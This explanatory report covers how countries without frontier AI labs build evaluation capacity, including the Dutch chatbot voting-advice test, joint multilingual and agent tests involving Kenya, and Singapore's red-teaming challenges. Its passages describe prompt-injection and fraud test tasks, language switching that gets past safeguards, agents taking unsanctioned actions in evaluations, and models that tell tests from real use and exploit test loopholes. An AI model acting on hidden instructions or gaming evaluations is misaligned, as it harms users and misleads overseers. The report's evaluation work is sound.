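# Building AI evaluation capacity in countries without frontier labs

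## What it takes to test an AI system, and which states lack a frontier lab

AI evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system empirically to establish its capabilities, risks and safety properties. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier labs, test their own products, and several governments now have public bodies that also run evaluations. There are few frontier labs, and they are based in very few countries, but people nearly everywhere use their products, as do banks, courts and ministries. A government without a frontier lab in its country can rely on what others report about a model's behavior or learn to test models itself.

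Learning to test an AI system is only partly a technical problem, because some of what a test requires belongs to a foreign company that may refuse to share it. Other requirements are free or can be bought. Following one small test from the first question to the final decision makes the requirements easier to see.

### A small test, followed through

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of how chatbots respond when a voter asks which party to choose.

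More and more voters were asking chatbots for advice, and the authority started from the risk that bad advice to enough of them could tilt an election. It could not score that risk directly, so it needed a question with a countable answer: given a voter's views, which party does the chatbot rank first? NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government testing bodies, calls this kind of target the measurement construct. It advises evaluators to fix the construct before they run any tests, because the construct limits what they can later claim.

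Next the authority needed tasks. *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority prepared 200 typical voter profiles for each party then in the Dutch parliament, gave them to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) and asked for voting advice. This design is useful because a profile typical of one party's voters comes with a rough answer key, but a real voter may type something much vaguer. The design requires no more access to the models than any member of the public has.

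A language model can answer the same question differently each time, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. NAAIMES therefore recommends several trials per question, a small pilot before the full run, and complete logs that record the model's version and settings. Without those logs, an outsider may be unable to reproduce the result.

The authority scored the chatbots' advice against StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting tools that match voters to parties through about 30 questions. The chatbots put either Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom or the Green Left-Labour alliance first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Every party had the same number of profiles, so these two should have come first far less often, even allowing for overlap between parties with similar politics.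 The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the Farmer-Citizen Movement, even when the profile matched those parties' views.

Evaluators can easily count answers that are just a party's name, but they often have a second language model grade paragraph-length answers against a written rubric. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check a sample of those grades against human judgement.

The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, argued that chatbots should decline to give voting advice, as they already decline to explain improvised weapons. Four months later, a member of parliament asked what had come of the findings. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026) records the minister's reply that they had helped to prompt talks with the companies. No Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that give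 unreliable or opaque information, and national law gave too little basis for acting against general chatbots that people use for the same purpose. An internal briefing, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), records that the authority meanwhile repeated the exercise for the local elections of March 2026.

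### What harder tests need

The Dutch test was fairly simple because the risk showed up in ordinary use. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or break into a computer network on its own, is much harder.

Skilled staff matter most, because many evaluation errors can't be detected from the score alone. A model can look incapable because it refused a question, or highly capable because it found the answer file in its test environment. A hosting company may also serve a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. Staff also have to adjust prompts and settings to find out what the model can really do, a process called capability elicitation. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the result means little. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests as a rule of thumb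 that evaluators explore on two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the questions and keep 20–30% untouched for the final score.

A state can hire or train such people, though this is slow, and it can also pay others to do the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four arrangements: the government develops a test itself, works with contractors, funds outside groups through grants, or leaves the job to the AI companies. States can also use free software for running evaluations, such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Both come with many public benchmarks (ready-made sets of test questions), but these become less useful over time. Once all the leading models score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, and a model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. Public benchmarks may also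 miss local problems. A general benchmark would have been of little use to the Dutch authority, which was worried about Dutch parties.

Computing power is mostly a matter of money. An evaluator runs a finished model rather than training one, so the cost grows with the number of questions, trials and models. Asking four models a thousand questions ten times each produces 40,000 answers, all of which an automatic grader then has to score. NAAIMES says it is an open question whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. The French institute advises evaluators short of resources to settle first which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to begin with something light, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

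AI agents are models that use tools such as a web browser and work through many steps unaided. Because they can act, they need to be tested in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines from which they cannot affect anything real. Sandbox software is easy to obtain but hard to set up correctly. In July 2026 Britain's institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, and a newcomer should not expect to do better at its first attempt.

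Money helps much less with access to the model. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, or permission to train the model a little further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester all of the model's internals, including its trained parameters, or weights. Black-box testing of a released product is a weak way to assess dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model could do, and that query limits can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics.

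The timing of access matters as well as its depth. With pre-deployment access, a tester gets the model before its developer releases it, while the results can still change the release. A state without a frontier lab can negotiate for this access, but only the developer can grant it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to frontier systems as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to black-box access. Even Britain's access to new models was interrupted in 2026. Early access also does not guarantee a good test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

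Open-weight models are the main exception. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own computers, so a state can examine the inside of such a model without asking permission. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. A new institute can practise on open-weight models, and they are worth testing in their own right wherever local firms build on them. But they are a poor substitute for the newest closed models, because the capabilities that most worry governments tend to appear in the leading models first, and testing one model does not establish how another behaves.

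A parliament can order tests of any model that a bank or hospital in its country uses, and a government can set conditions on the AI systems it buys. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline calls for checks before a system goes into government use and again after a major model update, but it binds only those who sell to the government. No domestic statute lets a state license a company abroad or inspect a model that company is still training.

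### States without a frontier lab

As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. China is the other centre of frontier development. Nearly every other country lacks a frontier lab.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies' models below that threshold. The definition therefore puts some rich countries with real AI industries in the same group as Kenya and Peru.

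Training settles much of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. A state that hosts no frontier developer cannot regulate at that stage. It has to deal with finished models from companies that it can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues also require that the jurisdiction have some weight as a market or rule-maker, which makes sense for a study of legislation but leaves out most poor countries. For the question of who can test, it is enough that a state hosts no frontier developer, which includes Bangladesh as well as France.

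### AI safety institutes and their network

Many of these states have set up an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models. The names vary (Britain's is the AI Security Institute, or AISI). In November 2024 governments founded an international network of these bodies. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's title. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members, including Kenya, have run joint tests, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice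 guide.

The network has ten members, not including China. Only the United States hosts frontier developers, so most members are governments that test models developed elsewhere.

The institutes are tiny compared with the companies whose models they examine. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts their average budget at 10 million dollars and their staff at a few dozen people. These figures are only a rough guide, since the paper gives no breakdown by institute and counts eleven members while the network lists ten, but even on a generous reading the institutes would still be far smaller than the companies.

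Most institutes also lack the power to compel developers. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, but only the European Union's can act on its findings. The EU's AI Office can request information from a developer, run its own evaluations, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

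### What "capacity" covers

When a government or donor promises to build evaluation capacity, it usually means the ability to run a test, which requires staff, software, computing power and some form of access to the model. An institute can have all of these without being free to choose its own tests and publish the results. Even with that freedom, it may find that nothing happens when a model fails. Help with testing ability, independence or the response to failures can leave the other two unchanged, and a count of trained staff or completed tests will not show whether an institute is independent or whether its findings have any effect.

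A tester's freedom to choose what to test and to publish the results depends on who controls the things it has to borrow. A developer that grants access as a favour can withdraw it, so the tester has a reason to be tactful even if nobody mentions this. A partner that supplies both the questions and the scoring has in effect decided which risks count. Testers sometimes stay silent for reasons other than pressure. The Canadian institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency but would still have evaluators withhold dangerous biological or hacking material and methods for defeating safeguards. A published finding that the developer would rather not have seen is a better sign of independence than how much a tester discloses. The Dutch authority produced such a finding, and it probably helped that it tested public chatbots and so did not need the companies to grant it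 access.

The power to act on test results is scarcer. Schwab and colleagues collected 136 legal and policy provisions on AI evaluation across their twenty jurisdictions, of which six are in binding law. Only two of those six impose testing on the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law (the paper's abstract counts only the EU's). In 90 of the 136, the testing is self-assessment. An institute doesn't need the power itself, since a purchasing ministry or a bank supervisor can act on its results, but somebody with power has to receive the findings and have a reason to use them.

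Schwab and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the gap outside the EU is in authority rather than capability. The evidence that authority is missing is strong, but the claim that capability already exists is much weaker. Their mapping records which bodies exist and what mandates they hold, and they acknowledge that it does not show whether those bodies have the specialists, budget or technical means to do the work. Many institutes have a few dozen staff each and may be short of both authority and capability.

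Nuclear safety and medicines regulation are useful comparisons because countries have long had to oversee technology developed elsewhere, often with help from foreign money and advice. European governments paid to strengthen nuclear regulators after the Chernobyl accident, and states that import reactors have had to create regulators to license them. The World Health Organization grades national medicines regulators on a scale of four maturity levels. Both fields are old enough to show whether a regulator still functions after its advisers leave, while no AI safety institute is. However, a reactor stands on national soil and needs a licence to operate, and a country can stop a medicine at the border, whereas a chatbot can run in a data centre abroad and its developer can change it overnight. Where outside help produced a capable regulator, its success may therefore be partly due to legal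 powers that AI testers mostly lack.

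## Kenya and the joint tests run by the network of AI safety institutes

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) searched the public record and found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems, but no dedicated computing power. The network's joint testing exercises of November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025 give the clearest view of what the institute can do. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026.

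Joint testing looks like a good way to build capacity, since a new institute can learn by working on real tests with experienced institutes. How much it learns presumably depends on which parts of the work it gets to do.

### One test, three scores

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and a question set in fourteen languages (MMMLU). The organisers suspected models had already mastered the first two. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they mainly wanted to learn what happens when several governments run the same test.

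On the maths problems, Singapore reported 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, though all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they allowed answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

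Scores on the reading test varied more, and debugging could not remove the differences. The American team, which wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first, got 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and recall. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. None of these scores is wrong, but a government that saw only one would misjudge how reliable it was.

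The United States ran the multilingual test alone. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but all the worked examples were in English, which may account for part of the gap. The network's report names only the three lead institutes, so it is unclear whether Kenya had any part in testing Swahili, its national language.

The pilot gave the network a good reason to standardise. If small differences in software can change a score by six points, countries' results can't be compared unless everyone uses the same setup. The easiest way to guarantee that is to let one institute run all the tests.

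### Ten languages on Singapore's platform

In the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led the multilingual strand, which tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, kept to their safety rules in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts in total. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software, and had a third model grade the answers. Native speakers at the other institutes graded the answers again, using a guide Singapore wrote. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter on them.

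Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were within about 10–15 points of those in English. Results were weakest for jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in a single category. The report labels the models A and B without identifying them, so a Kenyan bank choosing between them couldn't tell which was which.

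Kenya's annotators caught failures that an outsider would have missed. Models switched to English halfway through an answer. One model refused to reveal a secret word but included it in the same reply. The automatic grader marked another reply as not a refusal, even though it began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

Besides grading, two members, Japan and Australia, reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems with the same settings, to check whether the hosting arrangement affected the results. Australia could draw on Data61, the data science arm of its national research agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). There is no record of a similar rerun in Kiswahili.

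Britain led a separate strand on hacking ability. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on an internal French benchmark, for about 130,000 runs in all. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the shared format saved time on the analysis, and warns against using either strand to judge whether a model is fit for release.

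### Kenya's ten tasks

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the user asked for something harmless that a careless agent could get badly wrong, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

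Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools they needed, and the rest came from public benchmarks. In one Kenyan task, the agent has to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for resetting the PIN of their M-Pesa mobile money account. Few testers in London or Singapore would have thought of it. The task was also useful outside Kenya, because Canadian annotators found that both agents refused it in English but carried it out in Telugu, a language of southern India.

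Both agents did poorly in every language. The larger one, a closed model, behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one in 14–35%. In Kiswahili, the rates were 51% and 20%. The smaller agent refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information.

In Kiswahili, the larger agent passed all thirteen fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction, compared with about 31% of the same tasks in English. The Kiswahili result may overstate the agent's safety. Canadian testers saw a milder version of this pattern in Farsi and suspected that the agents weren't proficient enough in the language to follow the hidden instruction. If that also explains the Kiswahili score, the apparent safety will disappear as models get better at Kiswahili. The score could also be due to chance, since it comes from one run of thirteen tasks.

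In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks, and varied one setting at a time. Raising the limit on the text an agent could use from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

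Over the two later exercises, Kenya went from grading answers to writing questions. Each report lists four Kenyan authors. Neither report mentions Kenya running a model, and Singapore ran Kenya's ten tasks.

### Why the automatic graders did badly in Kiswahili

Two language models graded every run in the fraud and leakage strand, and native speakers graded the same runs. One model disagreed with the native speakers 15–36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23–41%. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's figures for Kiswahili are slightly above those ranges, at 38% and 42%.

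Kenya's annotators passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili runs, so a grader that marked every run as unsafe without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, less often than either judge did.

The judges' language ability was part of the cause. The developer of the less accurate judge lists only English as a supported language. In another of Kenya's tasks, the agent poses as a salesperson and gives a customer a payment code to dial. Both agents did this in English and in Telugu, but that judge marked it as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

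The runs were also harder to grade. The smaller agent replied in Kiswahili to only 74% of the Kiswahili prompts, and it often asked for more information when it should have refused, which leaves even a human unsure how to grade the run. On the fraud tasks, the weaker judge disagreed with Kenya's annotators on 53% of the smaller agent's runs, but only 22% of the larger agent's. Translation added noise because members had to translate parts of the simulated tools as well as the prompts, and a name changed in one place but not the other could break a run.

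Scarce training data doesn't explain all of this disagreement. Canada describes Farsi as a low-resource language, yet the two judges disagreed with its annotators only 22% and 27% of the time. Mandarin has plenty of data, yet Australia reported disagreement of 34–65% across the two judges and two kinds of task, against 30–45% for Kiswahili. Australia attributes part of this to runs that its annotators couldn't classify, which the headline figures leave out. In the February exercise, disagreement with the automatic grader was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and below 5% in Kiswahili. The Kiswahili figure may be too low because, according to Japan's chapter, the February annotators could see the automatic grade while choosing their own, which probably brought the two closer together. Singapore kept the grades separate in July.

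Kenya's institute could not change the unreliable automated judges, but they had little effect on the published results because the pass rates rest on human grades. Kenya's staff decided the Kiswahili scores, using Singapore's guide. The judges matter more when a developer updates its model and somebody has to repeat the test. With a reliable judge, repeating it takes mostly computing time. Without one, Kenyan staff have to read 312 runs again. If they trust the judges instead, they will probably think the agents safer than they are, because in most languages the judges erred towards leniency.

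France's institute controlled the setup, so it could test a change to the judge. Its staff noticed that the judge's instructions included a step for identifying the type of task, which the evaluators already knew. They wrote new instructions without that step and tried them in a full run on a model they hosted themselves. Kenya recommended tuning the judges for Swahili, but there is no record that it had the means to try this.

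Control of the setup does not guarantee reliable scoring, however. Singapore chose the graders and annotated the Hindi runs, but the weaker judge still disagreed with Singapore's staff on 44% of the Hindi fraud tasks and 52% of the Hindi leakage tasks. Hindi therefore fits poorly with Adan and colleagues' claim that the scoring tools did worst in the languages of the participants who had least control over the tools, though they fairly point out that India has no institute in the network. Telugu and Kiswahili fit the claim better, because Canada graded the Telugu runs and Kenya the Kiswahili runs, and neither country is recorded as having run the tests.

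### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues built a framework for describing this kind of arrangement, called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use computers and models, including how long that access lasts and who can end it. Adequacy covers whether a test is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the place it is meant to describe. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep operating without anyone else's approval.

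Power over a joint test has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, by what method and with what scoring. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. The stronger form of design authority is framework authority, the power to set rules such as what counts as harm and which grader to use. The weaker form is content authority, the power to add tasks or languages under rules that someone else has set. Kenya's gain between February and July 2025 was in content authority.

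Crossing the two parts of power gives four positions:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by money or staff | Dependent innovation: cannot run or repeat the test without a provider |
| **Does not design the test** | Execution without design: runs tests that others wrote | Extractive collaboration: supplies data or labour to someone else's test |

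Adan and colleagues use the EU's AI Office in July 2025 as their example of execution without design. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced that the office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, but there is no record of it adding tasks or methods. Adan and colleagues class Kenya's part in the same exercise as extractive collaboration with minimal independence. "Extractive" is a harsh word for work that gave Kenya part of the design authority, co-authorship and a chapter of its own. The label better describes what Kenya was left with afterwards, since there is no record that it could run its own tasks again.

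To find out whether poverty alone explained this, they coded what each of the ten institutes did in each of the three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, so there are 29 records.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or added new design work to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
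| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In July 2025, Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya all contributed substantially to the design without leading, and Kenya was the only one of the four that ran no tests. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded runs. It handled translation, grading and write-ups for languages, much as Kenya did. Adan and colleagues conclude that national income can't fully explain who runs the tests, and that how the network divides the work also matters.

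### Twelve African projects

They also applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. Two are Kenya's contributions to the joint exercises. The others range from language benchmarks to medical imaging, and include two critiques or reviews that didn't involve running any models.

Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for its high-end graphics processors, which it used for about 20 hours in total. SAfriSenti, a project at South African universities, labelled the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models on them. It had no outside funding and relied on university machines, some paid cloud services and volunteer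 annotators.

Neither Lelapa AI nor Masakhane had unusual resources. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, used eight powerful processors to build and test a small language model, but was rated only "partial" because its access to the processors depended on free credits that Microsoft could withdraw. Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of Uhura's co-authors. Uhura was also rated partial.

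The most instructive case is a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona. The researchers trained an image model on Spanish scans, checked it on Danish ones, and tested it on scans of 120 patients from hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria. After they adjusted it using data from a few local patients, it worked very well. Ten co-authors came from African institutions and are credited with collecting images. All the computing and analysis took place in Spain, on a single consumer graphics card.

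Many university hospitals could get a card like that, so a shortage of hardware can't explain why the African sites had no part in the analysis. Adan and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the study. The documents don't show how much each of these contributed, and it is also possible that nobody at the hospitals wanted to do the analysis. Donating graphics cards to the five hospitals would probably not have changed their role.

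### Dependence or division of labour?

Adan and colleagues' main result is that no African project with design authority but without infrastructure authority had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly built into their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but the definitions in fact guarantee it. Their codebook reserves "high" for evaluators that control design, execution and publication, and uses "partial" for those that control design and publication but depend on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A project on borrowed infrastructure therefore could not have scored above partial, however freely it worked, and studying more cases would not have changed the result.

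The ratings also depend on a debatable choice. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant, but treat a company's credits as only partly controlled. That is reasonable for a single study, but an institute that has to test new models every year is also seriously dependent on its funder if its grant may not be renewed. Under a stricter standard, Sunbird would lose its high rating.

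For states that want to test frontier models, a bigger worry is that neither of the two successful projects needed a frontier lab's permission. Sunbird evaluated speech models it had trained itself, and SAfriSenti adapted existing multilingual models. The African projects that did test leading closed models had to go through the companies' own services. The twelve cases are good evidence that useful evaluation can be cheap, but they include no African evaluator with secure access to a closed frontier model.

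Seven of the 29 joint-testing records are blank because the pilot report names only its three leaders. Official accounts of the July 2025 exercise also differ on who led it. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain, while *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds Japan. If that page is right, Japan led the exercise but has no recorded run of its own, which would be an exception to Adan and colleagues' finding that the leaders always ran the tests.

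Canada's row also needs a qualification. In its Telugu and Farsi chapters, Canada describes running the task prompts through Granite Guardian, a small safety filter, which flagged nearly all of the harmful ones. Canada ran this model on its own initiative to follow up a weakness it had found in the official graders. Adan and colleagues may not have meant to count such a run, because Granite Guardian was not one of the agents under test.

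That makes the comparison with Kenya harder to interpret. Adan and colleagues use Canada to show that a country can end up without a testing role for reasons other than poverty. But Canada could surely have run the tests if it had wanted to, so its case also suggests that leaving them to others can be an ordinary division of labour. Kenya may have made the same choice. With four authors to Singapore's twelve, it could sensibly have decided to spend its time on fraud tasks and Kiswahili, where nobody else could replace it. Or it may have wanted to run tests but lacked the computing resources. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from the documents whether a role was chosen or imposed, and they plan interviews to find out.

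The network could let every member rerun the tests in its own languages while one institute still runs the main test. The pilot showed why one institute should run it, and Kenya's results are comparable with France's or Japan's only because Singapore did. Australia and Japan reran the tests in their own languages in February 2025 without spoiling that comparison. Adan and colleagues would go further and have each participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive direct access to models and computing power on written, multi-year terms. They also want the organisers to check automatic graders in every language, let participants publish separately, and let them keep the tools they helped to build.

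Kenya could already do some of this. Vij and colleagues put the February 2025 questions and scoring methods in Moonshot's public repository, and the two models are open-weight, so Kenya could repeat that exercise without anyone's permission. It would need computers, which it could rent, and staff who have set up such a run before. If Kenya's institute reran the Kiswahili prompts and got close to Singapore's scores, that would be better evidence of capacity than another credit on a joint report. If it failed, the institute would learn whether it was short of money, skills or time.

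## Singapore's route to running its own tests

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier lab, yet it led all three of the network's joint exercises. When it joined the network, it already had its own testing software and a research centre whose funding began two months before ChatGPT came out.

### Two toolkits and a research centre

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a government board that promotes Singapore's digital economy and regulates its telecoms and media companies. In 2022 it launched A.I. Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies could use to run technical tests on their own AI systems and show others the results. Ten companies helped try out the first version, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022).

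A.I. Verify could check a conventional model, such as one that scores loan applications, for fairness and robustness. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, explains that it could not evaluate large language models, which within a year or so were the models people most wanted to test. IMDA launched a second tool, Project Moonshot, on 31 May 2024. IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) describes it as open-source software that combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singapore later ran the multilingual joint tests on it.

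The research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, dates from the same week in June 2022 as A.I. Verify's announcement in Singapore. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds science in Singapore, put S$50 million (about US$39 million at late-2026 rates) into it. Besides testing AI, the centre was to work on ways of analysing data without exposing it, help companies turn research into products, and train 100 researchers.

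On 22 May 2024 IMDA designated this centre as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The designation gave a new title and task to a body that already had a host university, a grant and a research programme. Moonshot came out nine days later, so work on it must have started before the institute existed.

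### Mandate, money and staff

The institute's work is split between IMDA, which sets the policy and deals with foreign governments, and the university centre, which does the technical work in partnership with IMDA. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute, which is a lot for a small body: testing methods, the safe design and deployment of models, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the testing more narrowly, giving priority to how models behave across languages and cultures and to how agents behave. It adds studies of social effects such as emotional dependency on chatbots, but neither list includes weapons or hacking.

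The official pages are much less clear about resources. They describe the S$50 million as a grant to the whole centre from 1 October 2022, but don't give an end date or the institute's share. If the grant runs for five years, it comes to about US$8 million a year for the whole centre, less than the US$10 million that Galdon Clavell and Magaard put forward as the average institute's budget. IMDA may well pay for some of the testing separately. There is no published headcount either. The figure of 100 researchers is a training target for the centre, so it is weak evidence of how many people test models. The number of Singaporean authors on the July 2025 joint report, twelve, is better evidence, though some of them may have worked on it only briefly.

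### Red teaming in nine countries

The best-known testing project that Singapore has run itself is a red-teaming challenge, first held in late 2024. It tested whether language models repeat harmful stereotypes about social groups in Asia in ordinary use, both in English and in regional languages. A benchmark written in California would miss most of these stereotypes, because the person writing the questions may not recognize an insult about a particular region or caste.

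IMDA worked with nine partner institutes and drew up a taxonomy of biases for the nine countries involved. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 experts met on 5 November 2024 to attack four models and produced more than 1,000 successful prompts, or nearly twenty per expert. From 9 to 20 December, more than 300 people from seven of the countries did the same online. IMDA also credits annotators, so participants were presumably not always the only judges of the answers they elicited.

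IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean national programme built from a small Google model for South-East Asian languages. Including SEA-LION was a good decision because it subjected a domestic product to the same testing as the foreign ones.

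A thousand successful attacks are good evidence that the problem exists, and they give later testers questions that no public benchmark contains. But the total doesn't measure how often the models fail, because red teamers look for weak spots and drop lines of attack that don't work. It depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the models. Finding out whether Thai users meet more bias than Korean users would require a fixed set of prompts in both languages, which is closer to what the joint exercises used.

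Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public red teaming, supported the challenge, so Singapore's flagship project also drew on outside expertise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) includes this work as one of three cases. The other two were American exercises in autumn 2024, one of which was open to residents across the country. Unlike Kenya in the joint tests, Singapore was the organiser and could run a second round when it wanted one.

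Singapore held a second round of red teaming in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Participants tried to make finished applications leak data, whereas the first round had targeted bare models. IMDA used a capture-the-flag format, in which players win by extracting hidden information. The applications' security was inconsistent, and weaker in regional languages than in English. IMDA staff told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that switching language, script or slang could get past safeguards that seemed effective in English, and that an application's tendency to be helpful was itself a weakness. Because the second round changed both the target and the type of harm, its results can't show whether anything had improved since 2024.

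The institute has also tested agents with its South Korean counterpart, on twelve routine tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, the main result was that an agent could finish its task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data along the way. Twelve tasks are too few to measure reliably how often agents leak data, but they show that evaluators need to check the agent's steps as well as its final answer.

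### Testing what companies deploy

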